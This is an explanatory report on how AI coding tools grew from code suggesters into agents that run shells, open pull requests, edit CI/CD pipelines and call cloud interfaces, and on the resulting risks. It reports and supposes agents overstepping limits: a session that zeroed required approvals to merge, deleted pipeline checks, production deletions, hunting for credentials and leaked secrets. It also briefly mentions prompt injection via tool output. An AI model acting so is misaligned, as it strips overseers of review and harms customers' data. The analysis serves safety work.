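# From AI coding assistants to AI agents that operate cloud infrastructure and software delivery

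## How software reaches production and who can change it

AI coding tools use large language models, programs that generate text, to write and change software. The tools that came into wide use from 2021 suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. By 2026, newer tools could run commands, propose changes to a shared code base, alter the automated process that releases software, and call the interfaces that control live cloud systems. An *assistant* is an AI tool whose output has no effect until a person copies, accepts or runs it. An *agent* is an AI tool in which a program executes the model's output and feeds the result back to the model, in a loop. An *operator* is an agent that can itself change a release process or a running system. The harm a wrong output can do depends largely on where the tool can act between a programmer's machine and the software customers use, and on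 whose permissions it has.

### From a commit to a running service

A programmer works on a private copy of the code and saves each finished step as a *commit*, a labelled snapshot that the version-control program Git can restore later. The programmer uploads the commits to a branch, a separate line of work, on a shared server such as GitHub, and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. Colleagues review the added and removed lines, then approve the change or send it back. Meanwhile, a *CI/CD pipeline* (continuous integration and continuous deployment) builds the program and runs its tests. After the merge, the pipeline packages a release and installs it, usually first on *staging*, a copy of the live system for trials, and then on *production*, the system customers use.

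*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how code reached production at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, where Manji is technical lead. A change could enter the main or production branch only if an account other than its author's had approved it and it had passed a required check. The check examined the code, ran the test suite and tried out any database changes. Changes that reached the production branch went live automatically. In one typical case, a 922-line change passed the check, and a script then brought it up to date with the main code. An engineer approved that final version, the check passed again, and the change was merged 0.7 minutes later.

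Such rules are settings with gaps that matter once software acts through people's accounts. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the rules do not apply to administrators by default. Any person or program with write permission can also report a check as passed, unless the team has specified which application the result must come from. A reviewer's approval can end up covering code the reviewer never saw, unless the team cancels approvals when later commits alter the change or requires someone other than the person who pushed the latest commits to approve them.

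### Infrastructure, interfaces and credentials

Servers, networks and databases can follow the same path. With *infrastructure as code*, a team describes them in files, and a tool creates them from those files. HashiCorp's Terraform is a common tool for this, and the company's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* divides the work into writing, planning and applying. In the planning step, according to HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?*, the tool compares the files with what already exists and lists what it will create, update or destroy. The apply step then makes the changes. When someone works alone, Terraform shows them the plan and applies it only if they type "yes".

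Teams often have the pipeline attach a trial plan to the pull request, so that reviewers can see consequences that the edited lines do not reveal. For example, a two-line change that looks harmless may force Terraform to replace a database. HashiCorp warns that the plan after the merge may differ from the one reviewers saw if other changes were merged first or someone altered the infrastructure by hand, and advises reviewing the new plan before applying it.

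Terraform works by calling the cloud provider's interfaces, and anything else with the right key can call them too. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, separates the interfaces that create, change and delete resources from the everyday work those resources do. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* puts launching a server in the first group and the running server in the second. A direct call to one of these interfaces does not go through a pull request or tests. The provider checks whether the caller holds a valid *credential*, a key or token, and whether that credential permits the action.

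Credentials are usually stored where programs can find them. According to AWS, version 1 of its command-line tool checks for them in a fixed order: options typed with the command, variables in the terminal's environment, roles and files on the machine, and finally credentials that the cloud attaches to a container or virtual server. A program started in that terminal therefore needs no password of its own. It has *inherited permissions*, the rights of the person or service it runs under. AWS recommends short-term credentials over permanent ones. Expiry limits how long a stolen key works but doesn't reduce what the key permits until then.

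### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. The software around the model is called the *harness*.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
2. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, for example a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file.
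3. The harness executes the call and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

The model produces only text, which the harness turns into actions using its own permissions. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so a person who reads only the request and the closing message may see very little of what the agent did. Limits can also differ from tool to tool. Codex runs its own shell tool, which executes commands, in a *sandbox* that restricts access to files and the network. The sandbox does not cover tools that a user connects through MCP, a standard for linking models to outside services, so those tools must enforce their own limits. An agent might therefore have a tightly confined shell but also an open connection to a production database.

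Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent as a combination of a model, its tools, the environment they run in and the authority it has there. The risk arises when that authority exceeds what the task needs. In a small experiment, he gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and left secrets in the environment variables. The agent exposed them in all ten runs. When he removed the secrets from the environment, it exposed none and still finished every task. In a separate scenario that required only reading and writing files, the agent also used the shell in four of ten runs. Ten runs of an artificial task are not enough to estimate how often this happens in companies, but they show that an agent may have credentials it doesn't need, and that removing them can have almost no effect on its work.

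### The ladder of authority

The powers that coding tools gained between 2021 and 2026 form a rough ladder.

| Power | What the tool can do | What stands between a model's error and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest text | Display code or a command | A person, who has to accept or run it |
| Edit files | Change the working copy on one machine | Nothing before the edit; a person's review before the work is shared |
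| Run shell commands | Start any program the account can start | An approval prompt or a sandbox, if switched on; otherwise the account's permissions |
| Open a pull request | Propose a change to the shared code | Automated tests and a reviewer, if the branch rules require them |
| Trigger a pipeline | Start a build, test or release | The tests and approvals built into the pipeline |
| Call a production interface | Create, alter or delete live resources | The credential's permissions and any protection on the resource |

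The powers are ordered by how directly each can affect customers, but the order doesn't hold when credentials are left accessible. A shell with a production key in its environment can call production interfaces. Opening a pull request is often safer than shell access, since the main code doesn't change until the merge.

Goel points out that an agent in a tight sandbox can still start a pipeline workflow that runs elsewhere with production credentials and permission to deploy. In his experiment, pipeline scripts leaked secrets in all ten runs before he added a policy check and in none afterward.

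Some of the gates in the right-hand column may be off until a team turns them on. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines 121 documents covering four coding agents, the platform controls around them and the providers' terms. It follows a change through nine events, from task assignment to deployment, and classifies each safeguard by whether it blocks the work and whether a person carries it out. A required test, for example, blocks work automatically, while advice to "review before merging" relies on a person and blocks nothing. Of the 18 safeguards tabulated, 15 block the work, but vendors state the default setting for only six of those. Farrag and Saber inferred from the setup instructions that the other nine, including required approvals, required tests and deployment reviewers, are off by default.

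By default, when GitHub's Copilot agent opens a pull request, the pipeline does not run until a person with write access clicks to approve it. Farrag and Saber note that this person can approve it just as easily without reading the pull request.

### Changing the code and changing the rules

*From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) draws a distinction that is independent of the ladder. *Data-plane authority* is the power to act within a pipeline run, for instance to write a patch or rerun a test. *Control-plane authority* is the power to change the pipeline's configuration, its approval gates or the policy for releasing software. Both terms come from networking, and AWS uses them differently. It classes deleting a database as a control-plane action, although the deletion changes no release rule. From here on, this report uses the paper's definitions.

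Control-plane authority matters more because mistakes made with it last longer and affect more. A bad patch is a single change that the tests, the reviewer or the staging system can catch. If an agent instead removes a test, that check is lost for every later release, including releases written entirely by people. The pipeline may not look broken at the time, because without the check it runs faster and fails less often. Barnes and colleagues also worry about gradual escalation, in which an agent first writes patches, then edits workflow files, then adjusts deployment thresholds, with a sensible local reason for each step.

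They found no system that delegated control-plane authority without human approval. That finding rests on research prototypes and vendors' public documentation, and a team can give agents this authority without deciding to. At Bashi AI, the agent sessions used the technical lead's GitHub account, which could also change the branch rules. On 29 September 2026, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Every rule change that Manji found in the session transcripts came from an agent session. Many of these changes were deliberate exceptions under a recorded emergency procedure, but they show that the credential for approving a change could also suspend the requirement for approval.

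*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which agents wrote the code and did much of the technical review, while the human operator decided what entered production and kept the agents from accessing production data.

### One slow query at every level

How bad a mistake can get depends on the action's blast radius and reversibility. The *blast radius* is everything that one wrong action with a given credential can damage. Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the earlier state, and what would be lost in doing so. Jarmak (2026) states in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that blast radius depends on what the agent is able to do, and that a warning in its prompt does not reduce it. Such warnings are still common. The agent's instructions in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) let it edit files and run tests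 freely but tell it to ask before dropping database tables or modifying pipelines. This is a reasonable way to sort actions, but it depends on the model following the instructions.

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in PostgreSQL, a database program, on a server hosted by AWS. The page listing a customer's past orders has become slow because the database reads the entire orders table on every visit. The usual fix is an *index*, a sorted lookup structure that lets the database find the right rows without reading the whole table. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a standard index build blocks all writing to the table until it finishes, while an option named `CONCURRENTLY` avoids the block. Nobody would notice the block on a small test table, but on a very large one it might stop the shop from taking orders for many minutes.

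An assistant that only suggests a standard command does no damage itself. At worst, it gives bad advice, which the programmer can ignore. The command can cause an outage only if the programmer chooses to run it in production.

An agent with permission to edit files can write the command into a *migration*, a file of database changes that the pipeline will apply at the next release. Before that release, the worst it can do is overwrite work in the same folder, so the damage is limited to one programmer's copy of the code. Git can restore anything already committed, but uncommitted edits may be lost.

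When an agent works through a shell, the effect of a mistake depends on which database the terminal is connected to. If it is a private test copy, rebuilding it takes a few minutes. If the environment holds an administrator's credential for production, the agent can block orders with a careless index build, or delete the orders table while trying to recreate an improved version. A mistake can then affect anything the credential can reach. Cancelling the index build lets orders through again, though customers who gave up may not return. The shop has to restore a deleted table from a backup, and it loses any orders placed since then unless it also keeps a continuous log of changes.

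A pull request with the same migration does no harm while it is open, and the team can close it to withdraw the change. But the problem is easy to miss before the merge. The test database has only a few hundred rows, so the index builds instantly and the check passes, and the reviewer sees one familiar line. After the merge and release, the orders table stops accepting writes while the index builds. The team can stop the build or drop the finished index later, but neither step recovers the lost sales.

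An agent that can trigger the pipeline also chooses when it runs, which might be at the busiest hour of the day. If the pipeline applies Terraform plans without human approval, the agent could also destroy data. For example, it might decide that the database server is too small and edit a setting that Terraform cannot change in place. Terraform would then destroy the database and create an empty one. The agent can damage anything the pipeline's credentials can change, which is often far more than the programmer's own account can. The team can reinstall the previous version of the program within minutes, but it can recover the data only if a backup has survived.

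Control-plane authority adds a failure at this level that is harder to notice. For example, an agent might delete a pipeline check that rejects index builds without `CONCURRENTLY` to get its own change through. That index might build overnight without trouble, but the pipeline would no longer block the next unsafe migration, which might come months later from a different author. Restoring the check takes one commit, but someone first has to notice that it is missing, and then review every release made in the meantime.

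An agent with direct access to the production interface can try to move the shop to a larger server and, with a single call, delete the old one before the copy is complete. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* states that automated backups are deleted with the database and can't be recovered, while manual snapshots survive. However, the AWS user guide says that the caller can choose to keep the automated backups or take a final snapshot, and that AWS support might be able to recover a database for up to six days after the request. The shop's entire order history is at risk, and possibly every other database that the agent's credential can delete. The deletion protection setting blocks the call, but an agent whose credential also lets it modify the database can turn that setting off first.

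## From suggested code to executed commands, 2021 to early 2025

### Copilot and the code people accepted

GitHub (2021) announced Copilot on 29 June as a tool that suggests whole lines or functions while a programmer types. The suggestions came from Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained partly on public source code. (OpenAI later reused the name for its terminal agent.) Copilot could not run anything. A programmer had to accept each suggestion, so the main risk was that someone would accept flawed code and release it.

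Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues published the first systematic test of that risk, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, in August 2021. They started from the non-profit MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness and dropped seven that their method could not test. For each of the other 18, they wrote three short, unfinished programs that a careless completion would make vulnerable. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each program and discarded duplicates and any that would not compile. They checked each remaining completion only for the weakness its program was meant to test, using GitHub's CodeQL scanner where possible and otherwise reading the code themselves.

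Of the 1,084 resulting programs, 477 (44%) were vulnerable. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. In one of these, the program had to turn three random numbers into text. Copilot's top suggestion reserved 32 characters for each number, but a number can need 47, so the program could write past the end of the reserved memory, an error that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. Two smaller experiments, one on variations of a single database prompt and one on hardware designs, brought the total to 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable.

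Every scenario invited a known mistake, so that figure is not an estimate for everyday programming. It also leaves out some flaws, because Pearce and colleagues checked only for the weakness each scenario targeted. They did not have people complete the same programs, but a later study by Asare and colleagues comes closer to a comparison. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), they gave Copilot situations in which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot was more likely to write the original flaw than the corrected version, but it made the mistake less consistently than people do.

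The surrounding code made a large difference. When Pearce and colleagues asked for code to check whether a user was a moderator, 11 of 22 completions included a password or other credential in the code. When the file already loaded its database password from the environment, only 1 of 22 did.

Newer versions of Copilot suggested vulnerable code less often, though not in every scenario. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python scenarios for 12 weaknesses and found that the share of vulnerable suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%. Hard-coded passwords had disappeared. But in one scenario that involved loading data from untrusted sources, unsafe completions rose from 5 of 19 to 17 of 22.

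Requiring a person to accept suggested code was a weak safeguard against insecure code. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes a trial in which 44 professional developers worked both with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them get the code working, but none of them produced a fully secure version either way, even though they knew the researchers would assess security.

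Models have improved since then, but some of the working code they write is still insecure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code from 32 models in seven families worked and whether it withstood an attack. Each model wrote 100 solutions to 119 short tasks. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that passed both tests than the oldest did, but between 13% and 28% of the programs from each family's newest flagship worked but failed the security test.

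Results are worse on larger jobs. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and had six agents rebuild it from a description that did not mention security. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks, but even the best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25%. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found vulnerabilities in around 80% of agents' working solutions. These tests are much harder than the 2021 scenarios, so the results are not evidence that models have become less safe.

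Part of the problem is that users rarely ask for security. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), a general instruction to follow good security practice substantially improved new server programs. In the same experiments, every agent wrote less secure C and C++ code when the existing code was insecure, an effect already visible in 2021.

### Tool calling

Chat assistants, which spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, could suggest commands as well as code. The user copied a command into a terminal, ran it, and pasted any error message back into the chat. An agent's harness now does these steps automatically.

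*Tool calling* made it practical to automate that copying. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced it on 13 June 2023. A developer sends the model a description of each available function and its arguments. OpenAI had trained its models to recognise when a function would help and to reply with a request in JSON, a standard data format, instead of prose. In an example from Microsoft, the model's request to use a calculator contains the word "calculator", the numbers 73846 and 12, and a multiplication sign. The developer's own code then runs the function and returns the result (Willison, 2023).

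Programs could already extract such requests from ordinary replies, but an introductory phrase such as "Here is the JSON:" could make the extraction fail. A predictable format made it practical to run many calls in a row without a person correcting the replies in between.

OpenAI's announcement also warned that text returned by a tool can contain instructions, and that the model may act on them. Researchers now call this attack *indirect prompt injection*. OpenAI advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user before any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

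### Agents in code repositories

A few months later, *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a test of whether models could do real software maintenance. It consists of 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 Python projects on GitHub. For each problem, a model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The best-performing model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96%. In these first trials, a search program chose the files that looked relevant, and the model wrote a fix in a single attempt without running any code.

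In March 2024 the startup Cognition presented Devin, an agent with a shell, a code editor and a web browser inside a sandbox. Wu (2024) reported in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that it solved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of SWE-bench, and described tasks that required thousands of decisions. In one demonstration, Devin built a small website and put it online through a hosting service.

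*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system in enough detail to show where the improvement came from. At each step, the model writes a short thought and one command for the harness to run. SWE-agent adds its own commands to the Linux shell, including a viewer that shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that checks each change for syntax errors. If the check fails, the editor discards the change and prompts the model to try again.

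On a subset of 300 SWE-bench problems, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% when it received files from a search program and wrote a fix in one go. Letting the same model run commands and read the results in a plain Linux shell roughly quadrupled its score to 11%, and giving it SWE-agent's commands raised the score to 18%. These results gave developers a strong reason to let models use a shell despite the risks.

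Scores then rose so quickly that the tests stopped being useful measures of progress. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 problems that human engineers had checked. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting results on it. Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, evidence that it had been trained on them.

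OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, where scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. These scores come from different sets of problems, so they can't be compared exactly, and they are a poor guide to which current model is best. But leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of the rise, because OpenAI found far fewer of them in SWE-Bench Pro than in the earlier benchmark, and scores climbed just as high.

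SWE-bench scores measure an agent's ability but provide almost no information about its safety. An agent that deleted someone's unrelated files while fixing a bug would get full marks if the tests passed.

### The Model Context Protocol and the terminal

Early agents had only the tools their developers had built in. Developers had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an application with a service such as a bug tracker or database. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard meant to end this duplication. A small program, the *MCP server*, sits between the agent and the outside service. It gives the harness a list of tools in a standard format, and the harness passes the list to the model. When the model requests a tool, the harness forwards the request to the server, which calls the service and returns the result. Any agent that supports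 the protocol can use any MCP server.

The server often holds the credential for the service. The model may never receive the credential, but it can do anything with it that the server's tools allow. A programmer can therefore give a code-editing agent direct access to live customer data by adding a few lines of configuration.

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview. It ran in the programmer's terminal, where it could search and edit files, run tests and other commands, and upload commits to GitHub. Devin worked on a separate machine that Cognition had set up for it, whereas Claude Code worked on the computer that already had the programmer's files, logins and keys. It asked permission before running commands that could change something. The programmer still decided whether the model's work took effect, but now did so by approving actions, often many in a row,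 instead of reading code.

### What a shell adds

How much a tool call can do depends on the tool. In OpenAI's 2023 announcement, one example function, `get_customers_by_revenue`, can only list customers. Another, `sql_query`, accepts any database query, so it can also delete every customer record unless the database account is read-only.

Shell access is broader still, because it lets an agent start any program on the machine with the permissions inherited from the programmer. If the programmer has logged in to a cloud provider's command-line tool, the agent can use that too, and nobody has to write a connector first. The operating system can't distinguish the agent's commands from the programmer's.

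Shell commands usually take effect at once. The command `rm` deletes a file without moving it to a trash folder, and nobody reviews the deletion as they would a pull request. Many commands print nothing when they succeed. Yang and colleagues designed SWE-agent to add a line confirming that a silent command had run, but the line is the same whether `rm` deleted the right file or the wrong one.

Actions also build on each other. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing build. The agent concludes that leftover files are the cause and runs `git clean -fdx`, which deletes everything in the folder that Git does not track. The build now works, but the command has also deleted a settings file containing the test database's password. The programmer had deliberately kept that file out of Git, so it cannot be restored from a commit. When the program then fails to connect to the test database,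 the agent might search the computer for another password and find the one for the production database. Each action is an understandable response to the one before, but a person asked to approve them one at a time might not see that they were leading to production access.

### The arithmetic of long runs

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can fail often on long runs. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the run, then a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

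| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Matt Garman, the head of AWS, used this calculation in December 2026 when he introduced AWS Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against fixed rules. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes him as saying that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops gives "about a 35% success rate". The exact figure is 36.8%, though the rounding matters much less than the calculation's assumptions.

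Errors are not independent. An agent may make many errors in an unfamiliar project and few in a familiar one. Suppose half of all runs have an error rate of 0.2% per step and the other half have no errors. The average is still 0.1%, but now about 57% of 1,000-step runs finish without an error, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

A run can also succeed despite an error. Many steps only read files or search for something, and a bad search wastes only a few seconds. Agents can correct mistakes they detect. If an agent repairs nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate per step falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance of success over 1,000 steps rises from 36.8% to 90.5%.

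An agent can repair more errors when they are revealed quickly. Yang and colleagues found that models could struggle to recover from bad edits, which is why SWE-agent's editor rejects invalid ones immediately. Formal mathematics has an even better check, since a program verifies every step of a proof. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. An agent doing such work can make many mistakes and still finish, because the checker rejects invalid steps and the agent can try again, whereas a shell does not check whether a deletion is wise.

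Garman's 35% is therefore a poor forecast of how often real agents succeed. It is more accurate for long runs in which mistakes go unnoticed or cannot be undone.

### Failed tasks and harmful acts

If an agent fails to fix a bug, the programmer can usually just try again. But an agent can also do harm while completing its task, for example by deleting customer data as it fixes the bug. Each new attempt makes eventual success more likely, but it also adds actions that might do damage.

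Even if an action rarely does harm, the harms can add up over many actions. Suppose, for illustration, that each action has a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm and that a company's agents take a million actions a month. A thousand programmers would reach that total if each one's agents made 50 tool calls a day for 20 working days. The company should then expect an average of one harmful action a month. The chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

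This calculation also assumes that harmful acts are independent of each other. A faulty model update, or a misleading line in instructions that all the agents share, could cause many at once. If they always came in groups of ten, the average would still be one a month, but the chance of any harm in a given month would drop to about 10%. The long periods without harm might convince the company that its agents were safe.

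Testing can't easily rule out risks this small. If harm is independent from one action to the next, a company would need about three million realistic test actions with no harm to be 95% confident that the rate of harmful actions was below one in a million. A thousand harmless actions would show only that the rate was below about 0.3%. If the company instead removes an agent's permission to delete the production database, the agent can't delete it, however often the model makes mistakes, unless it can reach another credential with that permission.

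## Agents that open pull requests and edit pipelines, 2025 to 2026

The first version of Claude Code worked on the programmer's own computer, with access to the programmer's files, logins and keys. A *background coding agent* works on a separate machine while the programmer does something else, and submits its work as a pull request. It can damage less, and its changes are reviewed before they are merged into the main code. But the programmer no longer watches each step and can start several tasks at once, so more depends on the review.

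### From an issue to a pull request

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how the company's own background agent works. The agent runs on GitHub Actions, a service for CI/CD pipelines. Teams define each Actions pipeline, or *workflow*, in a settings file that they keep with the code. A typical task goes like this:

1. A person assigns the agent an *issue*, a bug report or request filed with the project, or describes the task in a chat.
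2. GitHub creates a temporary machine where the agent can read the project's code.
3. The agent edits the code on a new branch. It runs the project's tests and its *linters*, programs that look for suspicious or untidy code.
4. Automatic tools scan the changes for security flaws, leaked credentials and dangerous new packages, and Copilot's code reviewer gives a second opinion. The agent tries to fix what they find.
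5. The agent opens a draft pull request for a person to review.

A session can last at most 59 minutes. It can change only one branch of one repository and open only one pull request. An agent asked to speed up the online shop's order page could add the missing index, but switching to a larger database server would require a separate task if the team keeps its Terraform files in another repository.

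The temporary machine prevents some accidents that can happen in a programmer's terminal. If the agent runs `git clean -fdx` on the temporary machine, it can't delete a settings file that exists only on the programmer's laptop. It also won't find a cloud login left over from the day before. A team can still give the agent secrets or connect it to outside services through MCP, but each secret or connection increases what a mistake could affect.

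Cognition's Devin has a similar design. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Devin copies the project to a cloud machine and keeps its working notes there. OpenAI's Codex also delivers much of its work through pull requests, but it does not sign its commits, so the commit history may not show that an agent wrote the code once someone merges it. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of its agent's commits and the person who requested the work as co-author. Each commit message also links to a session log, so an investigator can later see what the agent did and who asked for it.

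### Powers that GitHub withheld

In April 2026, GitHub listed the limits on its agent. The agent could push commits only to its assigned branch, and it could not run `git push` or other Git commands itself. It could not mark its draft as ready for review, approve a pull request or merge one. The person who had asked for the work could not approve it either. Without that rule, a programmer could get around a requirement for a second person's approval by having the agent write a change and then approving it themselves.

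Only people with write access to the repository could give the agent tasks, and the agent never saw comments from anyone else. A firewall restricted the agent's internet access. Unlike instructions in a prompt, these limits don't depend on the model following them.

In April 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced, as a preview, the rule that a person must approve workflow runs on the agent's pull requests, using its existing procedure for code from outside contributors. The agent could still run tests on its temporary machine. But workflows may have access to credentials that this machine lacks, and a pull request can change both the workflow and the programs it runs, so an altered test could print a password to a log. GitHub therefore tells reviewers to check changes in the `.github/workflows/` folder especially carefully before letting anything run.

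### More ways to start work

The agent can't find out whether its code passes the repository's checks until someone approves the workflows, which slows it down. On 13 March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets workflows run immediately. The setting is off by default, and only a repository administrator can change it.

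Later that month, GitHub let the agent directly change pull requests that people had written. Until then, the agent had put its edits in a second pull request on top of the first, which the author could accept or ignore. According to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), a programmer could now mention the agent in a comment to have it push changes to the original branch, such as a fix for a failing test. Programmers could still ask for a separate pull request.

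In June, GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced *automations*, which start the agent without a person requesting each task. An automation runs a saved prompt every hour, day or week, or whenever someone opens an issue or updates a pull request. It might look for failing tests each night, try to repair them and open a draft pull request by morning. Its creator chooses which tools it can use and can, for instance, withhold the tool for pushing code from an automation that only labels new issues.

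Anyone with write access to a repository can create a Copilot automation. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* explains that only the creator can see it, and that even the repository's administrators can't. GitHub doesn't store automations with the code, so creating or changing one requires no pull request. Colleagues can read the log of each session afterwards, but they can't review the standing instruction beforehand. The resulting pull requests still need review, and the automation's creator can't approve them.

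Outsiders may also be able to influence the agent through automations, because in some repositories they can open issues containing hidden instructions. By default, GitHub ignores events triggered by people without write access, but a team can allow these events.

GitHub offers a second way to automate agents, called GitHub Agentic Workflows. According to the newsletter Main Branch, a team describes a job in plain language, and a tool turns the description into a standard workflow file. The agent then runs inside the pipeline, for example to work out why a build failed. By default, it runs in a sandbox with read-only access.

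GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* (2026) extended a simpler feature to individual subscribers. When a workflow fails, the user can click a button to send the failure to the agent, which investigates, pushes a fix and asks for a review. If the fault is in the workflow file, the fix changes the pipeline's own rules. That is a control-plane change, although the button appears to grant only data-plane authority, the power to act within a pipeline run. A reviewer may see the change only as a few edited lines of settings.

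### How widely programmers use agents

Many agents leave traces in the projects they work on. Robbes and colleagues searched for traces of 63 agents, including instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, commits that credit an agent as an author, and branch names such as those beginning with `copilot/`. They took their first sample from a list of GitHub projects downloaded on 29 August 2025. They excluded forks (copies of other projects) and included only projects with at least 10 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, at least one of them from the previous three months. By 21 February 2026, between 22% and 29% of the 128,018 projects in the sample showed traces of agents.

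Robbes, Matricon and colleagues repeated the analysis in early April for *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026). The share among the older projects had risen to between 26% and 33%. Among 12,794 projects created after August 2025 that met the same thresholds for stars, code and commits, it was between 72% and 76%.

The lower figure in each range counts only projects with a visible trace. The upper figure adds Robbes and colleagues' estimate of the adopters they missed. Of the new projects with agent files or references to them, 73% also had commits linked to an agent. They found another 1,510 new projects through commits alone. If commits also revealed 73% of the adopters without such files or references, there would be about 2,062 of these adopters instead of 1,510, which raises the total from 9,190 to 9,742.

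Even the upper figure may be too low. Programmers can turn off the lines that credit an agent, or commit the agent's work themselves. Robbes and colleagues noticed that the typical commit they had classed as human-written added 29 lines in the new projects but only 10 in the older ones. They doubted that people had started writing so much more per commit, and suspected that agents had written many of these commits. They also looked at 500 older projects where visible agent commits had stopped. Half had since updated their instructions for agents, so those projects were probably still using agents.

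False positives are a smaller problem. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand and found clear errors in at most 2% of each group. But some projects may have tried an agent once and kept only its instruction file.

The figure for new projects probably overstates how common agents are in new software. To enter the sample, a project had to reach 100 commits within a few months, which is easier with an agent. Many of the new projects were tools for AI agents, and one developer had created more repositories with traces of agents than Microsoft had during the period. The study also covered only public projects, so company code could differ.

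These figures also don't show how much freedom the agents had, because a programmer who approves every command in a terminal leaves many of the same traces as one who assigns issues to a background agent. The studies do show how much some projects relied on agents. Among projects with agent files, Robbes and colleagues could link more than a fifth of commits to agents in 42% of the new ones and 20% of the older ones.

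Pull requests show more directly how much work agents start themselves. GitHub published its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), in October. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September that began with an agent's draft. That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March.

Agents started about six times as many pull requests in September as in March, so they must have started about 18 million in March, out of roughly 108 million. By September the total had grown to as many as 275 million. The number that agents did not start had probably grown too, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Agents were therefore adding to the work awaiting review faster than they were replacing people's pull requests. Some pull requests from people may also contain code that agents wrote.

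### How often agents change pipelines

Agents mostly write ordinary code. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examines how often they also change the pipelines that check and release it. Ghaleb used part of AIDev, Li and colleagues' dataset of GitHub pull requests from five agents. That part, updated on 28 October 2025, contains 33,596 pull requests, mostly to popular open-source projects.

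Teams usually describe pipelines in YAML, a text format for settings. Ghaleb found 8,031 pull requests, in 1,605 repositories, that changed YAML files. Of 711,923 file changes, 23,161 (3.25%) were to YAML files. Programs use YAML for many other settings too, and only 7,817 of the YAML changes (about a third, or 1.1% of all file changes) were to pipeline files, nearly all of them GitHub Actions workflows. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the YAML changes as CI/CD configuration.

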